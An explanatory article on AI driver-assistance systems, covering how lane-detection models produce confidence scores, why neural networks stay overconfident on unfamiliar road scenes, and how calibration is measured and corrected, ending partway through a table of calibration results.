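# Unfamiliar Inputs and Misplaced Confidence in AI Driver Assistance

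## What does a driver-assistance system recommend, and what can go wrong with its confidence?

Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) help a human driver drive a car. Some only inform or warn, for example when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. Others steer, brake or keep a distance from the car in front while the driver supervises. Many rely on a camera behind the windscreen and a trained model, a program that learned to interpret road scenes from a large collection of example images. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in lane keeping assist, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, from 1.4% of US vehicles of model year 2015 to 86.3% of model year 2023. The EU has required the function in all new vehicles since July 2024, according to *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025).

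A recommendation is any output of a driver-assistance system that the driver can follow, ignore or override. For most recommendations, the model also produces a confidence score, a number used to estimate the chance that its answer is correct. Drivers rarely see this number. They get an icon, a vibration or nothing at all, and they remain responsible for the car throughout. The danger arises when the road looks unlike the training images, the model's answer is wrong but its confidence stays high, and the driver carries on as before.

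### From the camera to the driver

Take a car on a wet two-lane road at dusk, with lane keeping on and a worn line on the right. Carmakers keep the inner workings of their systems to themselves, so the early steps are easiest to follow in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from the company comma.ai. (NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into it after five crashes into stopped vehicles, as Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported.)

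The camera passes 20 frames a second to the lane detection model, according to *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022). Errors at this step have physical causes, such as water on the glass or glare from oncoming headlamps, which change the image before any software processes it. Garmin's *Lane departure warning performance tips* also mention a misaligned camera and a wrong setting for the height of the vehicle, faults that a driver could miss for months.

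The model uses each frame to compute where the lane lines run. It may miss the worn line or mistake a seam of tar for it. The original openpilot model is recurrent, meaning that it uses part of its result for one frame to calculate the next. This helps when a line briefly disappears, but it may also carry a mistake forward.

The system gives each lane line a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. The same network computes both from the same image, so the confidence is not an independent check on the position. The network can mistake a tar seam for a lane line and give it a confidence of 0.9. The confidence also covers less than a driver might suppose. It is only about whether a line exists, so the network can correctly detect a line with high confidence and still place it half a metre from where it is.

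Later software usually needs a yes or a no, so a threshold is used to convert the system's confidence into one. Yang and colleagues decoded the lane status that cars from three manufacturers send over their internal networks. Toyota and Lexus use a display state with four values. Hyundai uses a level from 0 to 3, where 0 means "not detected". Honda uses a continuous probability, which counts as "not detected" below 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 are treated the same once the threshold is applied. A higher threshold makes the car report a lost lane more often, which leads to more false alarms (warnings when the system is working well) and fewer misses (no warning when it is not).

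Errors can also occur between the model's output and the warning. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes dangerous situations that arose when openpilot combined readings from several sensors incorrectly, even though its detection model had detected the vehicle ahead. The forward collision warning was on throughout the experiments, but none of these errors triggered it.

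The system then applies further rules to determine whether to warn the driver. Production systems typically suppress a lane departure warning below about 60 km/h, when the turn signal is on, or when the bend is too sharp for reliable detection, according to IEEE's *Lane Departure Warning Systems*. Drivers receive the remaining warnings as a shaking wheel or seat, a tone like the sound of a rumble strip, or a light in the instrument cluster. For systems that steer and control speed continuously, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires manufacturers to prevent rapid flicker between "active" and "stand-by". This damping is sensible, but it may leave an outdated status on the display a little longer.

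Finally, the driver may be looking elsewhere, may misread the icon, or may have switched the function off after too many false alarms. Yang and colleagues judge missed warnings to be more damaging than false alarms. If the status still shows "detected" after the system has lost track of the lane, the driver has no cue to intervene when the car is most likely to leave it.

### Who must watch the road

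The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The main change in the driver's duties comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the human is still driving at both levels. According to a handout of the SAE chart from PAVE (2026), an education campaign on automated vehicles, this is true even when drivers have their feet off the pedals and are not steering, and they must supervise constantly. From Level 3 upwards the system does the driving while it is on, although at Level 3 the human must still take over when the system requests it.

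The levels describe who has which role, not how well they perform it. In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops monitoring the road "still has the role of driver". The document excludes pure warnings from the levels, and also lane keeping assist because it intervenes only briefly; neither relieves the driver of any duties.

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems and likewise leaves all responsibility with the driver. People disagree about how much this demands of drivers. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed new rules that allow such a system to start an overtaking manoeuvre without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that eye tracking cannot show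 whether a driver looking ahead is thinking about the road. The regulation's introduction supports this point, stating that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess mental ones.

### Kinds of recommendation

Recommendations differ in what they are about and in how much they ask of the driver.

- Warnings about the road. A lane departure warning, in the definition of BSI's *Lane departure warning (LDW)* (2023), detects that the car is about to leave its lane and alerts the driver by sight, sound or touch, without steering.
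- Warnings about the driver. Under Regulation 171 an eyes-on request must appear after five seconds of looking away. A hands-on request must appear after five seconds without a hand on the wheel, or up to ten if the driver's eyes stay on the road. Separate UN rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings were up for possible adoption in March 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.
- Demands to take over. A "direct control alert" tells the driver to resume unassisted steering, or steering and speed control, at once.
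- Suggested speeds. The car displays the speed limit it has worked out, and the maker may let the driver confirm or reject a change of speed before it happens.
- Suggested manoeuvres. The car proposes a lane change and waits. If the driver does not confirm, it must not begin.
- Displayed status. An "active" icon means, in the regulation's words, that the system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries". The icon therefore passes on an estimate, which may be wrong.
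- Advice in words. *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to alert drivers in advance. In one of its scenes the lane detection is working normally, but a sharp curve lies ahead.
- Silence. No light and no sound suggest to the driver that all is well.

Hands-on and eyes-on requests depend on the driver's hands and gaze, not on how well the system is detecting the lane. A driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead will receive neither request, even when the model is interpreting the road poorly.

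Silence is the hardest of these to interpret because it has so many causes. The car may be well inside its lane. It may also be crossing the line while the driver is braking or turning the wheel quickly, two of the situations in which an older Volvo gives no signal, according to Volvo Cars' *Lane Departure Warning (LDW)*. Garmin's device gives alerts only above 65 km/h, so at 60 km/h it is silent whether the car is in the middle of the lane or halfway across the marking. The model may also have lost the line, in which case it cannot detect a departure. The system gives no confidence level when it is silent, and the driver cannot tell from the silence which of these cases applies.

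### Confidence, trust and reliance

A confidence of 0.9 is useful only if it means what it appears to mean. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if 90% of the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of many outputs taken together, since a single lane line is either there or not. One mistake at 90% confidence therefore doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated.

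The definition also depends on which outputs are counted. Suppose a model gives 10,000 outputs with a confidence of 0.9. Of these, 9,500 come from clear roads, where 8,740 are correct (92%), and 500 come from sleet, where 260 are correct (52%). In total, 9,000 of the 10,000 are correct, which matches the stated confidence, but that confidence is far too high in sleet. If winter brings more sleet than the test data contained, overall accuracy will also fall below 90%. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. An average over all conditions, such as the widely used expected calibration error, can hide this kind of failure.

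A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If a right-hand line is present in 80% of frames, a model that gives 0.8 for every frame is calibrated but worthless, since it never distinguishes a road with a line from one without. Calibration does make the threshold meaningful. With a calibrated model, a threshold of 0.5 sets the status to "detected" when the line is more likely there than not. An uncalibrated model may give a score above 0.5 even when the line is probably absent.

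Confidence is a property of the model, while trust is the driver's expectation that the system will cope with the situation at hand. Reliance is what the driver does because of that trust, such as looking away or letting the car steer. Each can change without the others. The model's confidence may fall from 0.95 to 0.55 between one bend and the next, but if nothing changes on the dashboard, the driver has no reason to trust the system less. A driver may also trust the system a great deal and keep both hands on the wheel only because the car requires it. Cameras and steering sensors can record reliance, at least in part, but we can only infer trust or ask drivers about it. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do in the situation. According to Regulation 171, the better the system, the more likely the driver is to overtrust it, assuming that it always works and supervising it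 less.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

"The system could not handle the conditions" may describe at least four different things, and they call for different remedies.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the maker trained the model, so identifying it requires comparing the picture with the training data. A degraded camera misrepresents the road because dirt, glare or fog has removed something that a clean view would show. A road is outside the operational design domain (ODD) if the maker did not design the system for that type of road, speed, weather or some other condition, which one can check in the manual without looking at any images. A scene can also be ambiguous even when it is of a familiar kind. At roadworks, for example, an old line often remains visible beside the new one. A model may have learned from thousands of such pictures, taken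 by clean cameras, and still have no good grounds for choosing between the lines. A confidence near 0.5 is then correct, and harm comes only if the system applies a threshold and reports 0.55 as an unqualified "detected".

Regulation 171 reflects part of this distinction. It treats a blocked or misaligned sensor as a failure, which the system must be able to detect. The system must only "aim to" detect the limits of its design, called "system boundaries", and a maker may declare a boundary that the car cannot detect if the maker can justify to the approval authority why this does no harm. The regulation's guidance list of possible boundaries includes road types, lane markings, weather, light and road events. It does not include similarity to the training data, which is understandable because a boundary must be something a maker can verify or measure.

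According to Tesla's *Lane Assist*, the Model S steers away from a vehicle in the adjacent lane only between 48 and 140 km/h, on major roads with clearly visible markings. On a minor road at noon, with fresh paint and a clean lens, the lane model may well be confident and correct, but the driver still gets no such intervention. Better calibration would not help, because the problem is not the model's confidence. Either the car needs a map that identifies excluded roads, or the driver needs to know that the feature does not work on them.

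Low sun is harder to classify. It occurs daily on roads that run east and west, so a large training set probably contains many examples, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar images might treat it as ordinary. But where the sun has saturated the picture, the lane line is missing and training cannot recover it, although a model trained on many such frames can learn to assign them low confidence. This is mainly a case of a degraded camera image, and it may also fall outside the ODD if the maker has excluded such light. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, from the Chinese outlet 快科技 (2026), reports that glare, fog and airborne dust figure in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA was investigating in July 2026.

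When an overturned lorry lies across a motorway, the camera can be clean and the road of the right type, and no human observer would hesitate. But the model may have learned from many lorries, nearly all of them upright and seen from behind, and hardly any with the roof or axles towards the camera. A maker could declare accidents to be outside the ODD, since the guidance list mentions them. That helps only if the car can detect the accident, which may depend on the same model that has no useful experience of one. The model's confidence comes from the same training, so it will not necessarily be low.

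## Why do neural networks stay confident on inputs unlike their training data?

The simplest reason is that most classifiers calculate their confidence with the softmax function, which divides all the probability among the classes the network learned and leaves none for anything else.

Suppose a network sorts objects on the road into cars, lorries and motorcycles. Its last layer gives each class a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. For the back of an upright lorry the scores might be 2 for car, 6 for lorry and 1 for motorcycle. Probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so softmax first raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive and keeps their order. It then divides each result by the sum of them all. With K classes and scores s₁ to sₖ, the confidence in class i is

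pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)).

Here the lorry gets 98%. If we subtract 20 from every score, giving −18, −14 and −19, the lorry still gets 98%, because the subtraction multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A mattress in the road could score very low in all three classes, and the network would still report a lorry with 98% confidence if the differences were the same.

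With K classes, the winning class's confidence cannot fall below 1/K, which is a third when there are three classes. A network would also give each class a third for a blurred shape that could be any of the three, so even this minimum does not mean "none of these". Yes-or-no outputs also lack a "none of these" option. If d is the score for "line present" minus the score for "no line", the confidence that a line is present is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). "No line" represents the unmarked roads in the training data, not scenes the network cannot interpret.

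A network could be given an extra class for inputs that fit none of its other classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, training a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They mention autonomous driving as a case where unfamiliar inputs differ each time, so nobody can collect a representative set of them.

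### The ReLU argument

Softmax forces the network to divide its confidence among known classes, but that does not explain why one class gets 99% rather than a third. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind, must give one class such high confidence on some inputs far from their training data.

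A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. For any given picture, some units in the network are on and the others are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so each score is a linear function of the pixel values x:

sₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ.

The on-off patterns divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

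Multiplying every pixel value in a picture x by a growing factor α moves the input αx along a straight ray. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot return to it, and the number of regions is finite, so beyond some α the ray stays in one region. There, the difference between two classes' scores is α times a fixed number, plus a constant. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the difference grows without limit for almost every starting picture, and the confidence of the leading class tends to 1.

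If the scores for two classes differ by 0.5, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. Scaling the input adds no new evidence to the picture, but it raises the confidence. Ignoring the constant, scaling the input tenfold increases the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. Scaling it twentyfold increases the confidence to 99.995%.

Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant, only postpones the effect, since the difference between scores eventually outgrows any constant. The result depends on the architecture, however. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give each of K classes a confidence close to 1/K when the input is far enough away.

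### How much of the theorem applies to a camera?

The proof by Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a camera stores each pixel as a number between zero and a fixed maximum. They note that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, so they tested whether networks are still overconfident when pixels stay within the valid range. They took images of random noise, found the smallest factor α by which each had to be multiplied for a network to be 99.9% confident, and then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. The median α was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training data. After clipping, the networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images.

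For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the median factor was 8.1. That pushes about 88% of the values in a noise picture to the maximum, so the clipped result is mostly white. The experimenters chose the factor because it produced high confidence, so their test shows that such inputs exist within the valid range, but not how often a camera on a road would produce one.

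Fog lowers contrast by drawing pixel values together towards grey, whereas scaling drives them apart. An overturned lorry has pixel values as ordinary as an upright one's. Low sun comes closest to the scaling in the theorem, but only until the sensor saturates. For most scenes that matter to a driver, the theorem is therefore at best an analogy, and the explanation has to come from how training shapes the network.

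### Training keeps enlarging the scores

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. With two classes, the loss is 0.47 when the correct class's raw score is 0.5 higher than the other's, 0.007 when it is 5 higher, and 0.00005 when it is 10 higher. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger gap between the scores always reduces it further, even when the network already classifies every training picture correctly.

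Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, separate a network's list of class scores into its direction, which determines the winning class, and its overall size. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor above 1 raises the network's confidence without changing the winning class. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, the size of the scores kept growing, both for familiar pictures and for photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data. The same weights process both, so training that increases the size of the scores for cats also increases it for house numbers. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) traces the growth to the last layer, where confidence close to 1 is possible only with large weights.

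Wei and colleagues address the problem by holding the size of the scores constant during training. In one of their examples, a network trained in the ordinary way gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a familiar and an unfamiliar picture. With constant size, the confidence was 0.66 for the familiar picture and 0.14 for the unfamiliar one, close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes. However, 0.66 is low for a picture the network should recognise, which shows that these confidences need further correction before one can read them as probabilities.

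### Strange objects with familiar features

Large scores are harmful mainly because unfamiliar objects often produce the same internal features in the network as familiar ones. This happens because a classifier keeps the features that separate its training classes and discards much of the rest. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, which is known as feature collapse.

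A lane model might distinguish lane lines from bare asphalt by detecting long, pale, narrow shapes that run away from the camera. A ladder that has fallen off a van has two such shapes, and the task doesn't require the model to preserve information about the rungs between them. By the last layer, the ladder's features may be almost the same as those of a pair of lane lines, and then no calculation that starts from that layer can tell them apart.

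Li and colleagues produced this effect with a network that learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They showed it dogs and measured how far the dogs' features lay from those of the training pictures. This distance scored 0.537 at telling dogs from the known classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger networks do better but still have the problem. For 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar pictures passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures passed too. When the unfamiliar pictures showed striped textures, confidence was no better than chance at telling them from familiar ones.

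Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, compared the two explanations by training networks on five small image collections and testing each network on the other four. On the same scale, expressed in percentage points, they attributed a loss of 4.2 points to softmax extrapolating with rising confidence, together with ordinary ambiguity between classes, and 7.4 points to overlapping features. The balance varied between collections. Extrapolation accounted for a larger loss than overlap on pictures of clothing (9.7 points against 1.5), but a smaller one on a collection with 100 classes (2.0 against 17.5). The attribution to overlap is also indirect, since it covers whatever error remained after the best available correction.

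Pre-training on a much larger collection almost eliminated the overlap. But that experiment tested on satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which differ from each other far more than a foggy road differs from a clear one. On a harder comparison, Li and colleagues found that even a very large network, pre-trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error that no method based on its features could remove.

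### Evidence that networks become more cautious

Confidence does not always stay high on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on eight image and text datasets tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant is roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this means the probability given to each class moves towards that class's share of the training data.

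Kang and colleagues attribute this to signals shrinking inside the network. The weights of the later layers respond mainly to combinations of features that were common in training. A strange input has fewer of those combinations, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the fixed constants built into the network determine most of the output. This is compatible with the ReLU theorem, because scaling up all pixel values strengthens the signal, while the rotation and noise in these experiments weakened it. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are pictures deliberately altered to mislead a network.

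This finding is encouraging, but a cautious constant output is not necessarily safe. In the earlier example, where a right-hand line is present in 80% of frames, the constant is 0.8, so a dashboard with a threshold of 0.5 still shows "detected". Developers can choose a better constant by changing the training loss. In one set of experiments, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards, which were 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that ignores the picture then does best by abstaining. In a car, this would correspond to a warning that the system cannot detect the lane.

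The drift is also only a tendency over many inputs, and it grows as inputs become less like the training data. A road in light fog is only slightly different from that data, and the ladder may hardly register as different.

### Noise in the scene and lack of data

Choosing between an old and a new line at roadworks involves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. *JUCAL* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every answer for a given input. More pictures of the same kind do not reduce it, but extra measurements can. For example, a map of the roadworks might show which line is valid.

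Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as uncertainty that is high for an input the model has not seen before and falls once that input is added to the training data. Uncertainty about the overturned lorry is epistemic, since training on a few thousand pictures of overturned lorries would reduce it.

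Softmax can learn aleatoric uncertainty because the training data contain evidence of it. Say that in 100 nearly identical pictures of roadworks, the correct line is the left one in 60 and the right one in 40. If the network gives the left line a confidence of p, its average loss is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. Training therefore moves the confidence towards the true frequency. For a kind of scene that is absent from the training data, the loss contains no term at all. The confidence there is a by-product of weights that fit other pictures, and nothing in training makes it low.

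Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can give the same unfamiliar input low uncertainty, high uncertainty or anything in between. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses a simple test with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. An ordinary softmax network showed uncertainty only along the boundary between the classes.

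Part of the missing uncertainty becomes visible if one trains several networks on the same data and compares them. A common formula splits the uncertainty of their averaged prediction in two:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks.

The average of the networks' individual uncertainties represents aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network gives "line present" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Each network alone has only 0.08 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.92. If both had given 0.5, the total would also be 1 bit, but the disagreement would be zero. A single softmax output cannot distinguish these cases because there is no second prediction to compare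 it with.

The meaning of this popular formula is disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities, and that the disagreement term can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Li and colleagues raise the more practical problem that networks become more alike as the amount of familiar data grows, so they come to agree about unfamiliar inputs as well. For example, after training on a million more pictures of upright lorries, five networks could all give the same wrong answer about an overturned one.

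### Training on artificial outliers

If a network does not learn to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs by itself, developers can train it to. They add pictures that belong to none of its classes and, for those pictures, a second loss that is lowest when the network gives every class the same confidence, but choosing the pictures is difficult.

Hein and colleagues used random noise for half of each training batch. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence fell from 82.5% to the minimum of 10% on new noise, and from 80.0% to 32.7% on pictures of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other things, mean confidence barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%. With a stronger version of the training, which searched near each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, mean confidence on CIFAR-100 was still 76.4%. Training on noise corrects confidence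 on noise and on some other images, but much less on images that resemble the training photographs.

A recent method therefore creates outliers that resemble the training data. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) first train an autoencoder. This network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and can turn a code back into a picture. Small pictures get a code of 256 numbers.

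Tang and colleagues then apply optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. It is like assigning households spread evenly over a county to a limited number of depots, so that each depot serves the same number of households and total travel is as low as possible. Here the depots are the codes of the training pictures, and the households are random points. The solution divides the space into cells, one for each training picture, and the assigned code changes abruptly at the border between two cells. The researchers measure the angle between the codes on either side of each border and keep the 10% of borders where it is largest. At each of these borders, they blend the two codes and turn the blend back into a picture, which often looks like a mixture of two classes, such as a dog and a cat. These blends make up half of every training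 batch, and the network is trained on them with the loss that favours equal confidence.

The table gives the mean confidence on unfamiliar pictures that Tang and colleagues report, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary training | With blended pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84.2% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 86.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 86.0% | 64.8% |
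| ImageNet | Other objects (OpenImage-O) | 43.8% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | Nature (iNaturalist) | 35.8% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet | Scenes (Places) | 48.3% | 45.8% |

The improvement is large for house numbers but modest for full-size photographs, which are closer to what a car's camera records. Although the paper describes accuracy as intact, errors on familiar pictures rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, mean confidence on familiar pictures rose to 88.9% while accuracy fell to 73.6%. This 15-point gap is inconsistent with the paper's expected calibration error of 2.7%, because that error cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

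Tang and colleagues tested the method only on classifying whole pictures, using collections of digits, clothing, house numbers and general photographs. None of the tests involved driving. A lane model must also place a line, and the tests did not measure how the method would affect that. Each blend also combines just two training pictures, so a mixture of two motorway frames might resemble roadworks with two sets of lines, but it is unlikely to resemble the underside of a lorry.

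Methods that lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs can also cause problems for a system that has to keep working in bad weather. When Li and colleagues trained a network on outliers from another photograph collection, its accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on pictures altered in ways that don't change the right answer. Tang and colleagues count it as a success that their method lowers mean confidence on artificially degraded CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.2% to 70.8%. But a degraded photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and their comparison doesn't include accuracy on these pictures, so it is unclear which confidence figure better matches how often the network is right. A lane model that lost confidence in every light mist would give its driver false alarms on roads where it was placing the lines correctly.

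## How is miscalibrated confidence measured and corrected when road conditions change?

Lowering a model's confidence helps only if it brings that confidence closer to how often the model is right. Checking this requires labelled data, in which someone has recorded the correct answer for each output. Developers can collect labels before release, but a car on the road has none. It can only apply corrections that developers worked out under earlier conditions, and these may not suit the current ones.

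### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few outputs in a test share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

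The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal. Each bin counts in proportion to its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a camera model makes 1,000 detections in clear weather and 1,000 in fog.

| Weather | Detections | Confidence | Correct | Gap |
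|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Clear | 400 | 0.70 | 65% | 0.05 |
| Fog | 600 | 0.90 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Fog | 400 | 0.65 | 45% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05 in clear weather and 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26 in fog. The model's average confidence fell from 85% in clear weather to 80% in fog, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 54%.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used these tools to compare a five-layer network with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 classes. The small network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. For high-risk uses, the paper also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. In the fog example above, it is 0.30.

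### What ECE hides

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Say that 500 detections have a confidence of 0.82 and are 92% correct, while another 500 have a confidence of 0.88 and are 78% correct. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.85 gives an ECE of 0.10.

The average also gives little weight to rare conditions, as in the earlier sleet example. If 5% of detections come from the fog in the table and the rest from clear weather, the ECE is 0.06, barely above the clear-weather figure.

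Objects the model never detects are a more serious omission from expected calibration error (ECE), because they have no confidence score to include. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving pictures and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. At night, the smallest detector, YOLOv8n, found only 9% of the 57 buses, and its average precision, which rewards finding objects without inventing others, fell from 0.60 to 0.26. Yet its ECE was 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night. Mahin and colleagues interpret the low ECE as a sign of reliable confidence. That may be true of the boxes the detector drew, but ECE does not account for the buses it missed.

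Another of their detectors, DETR, had an ECE of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. It was also by far the least accurate in clear weather, at 0.28, so its poor calibration may come as much from its training as from its design. The clear-weather images came from one dataset and the others from another, so the comparison mixes the effect of weather with that of changing datasets.

A detector can also lower its ECE by drawing many boxes with very low confidence. If the fog example included another 9,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, and 1% of them were correct, their confidence would match their accuracy. The ECE would drop from 0.26 to 0.026, even though the original 1,000 detections had not improved. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) limits this effect by calculating the ECE at 12 confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, discarding the boxes below each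 threshold, and averaging the results.

A detector can be right that an object exists but wrong about where it is, so they also define a stricter version of ECE. It gives full credit for a box whose centre is in the right place, half credit if the centre is a metre off, and none if it is two metres or more off. For a camera-based detector on ordinary driving data, the calibration error was 8.6% under the usual definition and 27.2% under the stricter one.

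A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is not useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The earlier lane model, which gave 0.8 for every frame because 80% of frames contained a line, has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. A second model gives 0.95 whenever there is a line and 0.05 whenever there is none. Its ECE is worse, at 0.05, but its Brier score is far better, at 0.0025.

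### Temperature scaling

The most common correction works on the raw score behind the confidence. For a yes-or-no output this score, the logit, is the difference d between the scores for "yes" and "no". Temperature scaling divides it by a constant T:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a number T. A logit of 4 gives a confidence of 98%, but with T = 2 it becomes 2, and the confidence falls to 88%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled data kept out of training, without changing the network. Guo and colleagues found this single number surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, often better than more elaborate corrections.

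Dividing the logit by a positive number never changes its sign, so a "line present" output above 50% stays above 50%. A dashboard that shows "detected" from 50% upwards would therefore show the same thing after the correction. The corrected confidence matters only to software that uses the value itself or applies a different threshold.

Guo and colleagues' main stated assumption is that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Suppose outputs with a logit of 4 are 88% correct in clear weather, so the right temperature is T = 2. If such outputs are only 60% correct in fog, the right temperature there is about 10, but a car using T = 2 will still report 88%. Fitting T on fog instead would make the car report 60% on clear roads, where it is right 88% of the time. If accuracy in some condition falls below 50%, no temperature can correct the confidence for a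 positive logit, because it always stays above 50%.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on photographs altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on unaltered and slightly altered photographs, but the ECE rose significantly as the alterations grew stronger. Even then, it was lower than without temperature scaling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test on satellite images in which temperature scaling did not help one group of models under heavy cloud. Their average ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it.

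The most detailed recent figures for driving come from Beemelmanns and colleagues. They fitted several corrections on nuScenes, a collection of city driving recordings, and then applied them to versions of the recordings with ten kinds of artificial corruption. The table gives the calibration error, in percent, of their camera-based detector. Isotonic regression, in the last two rows, replaces the formula with a rising step function that assigns each range of raw confidence the accuracy observed in that range.

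| Correction | Ordinary data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| One temperature | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| One temperature per class of object | 5.3 | 10.3 |
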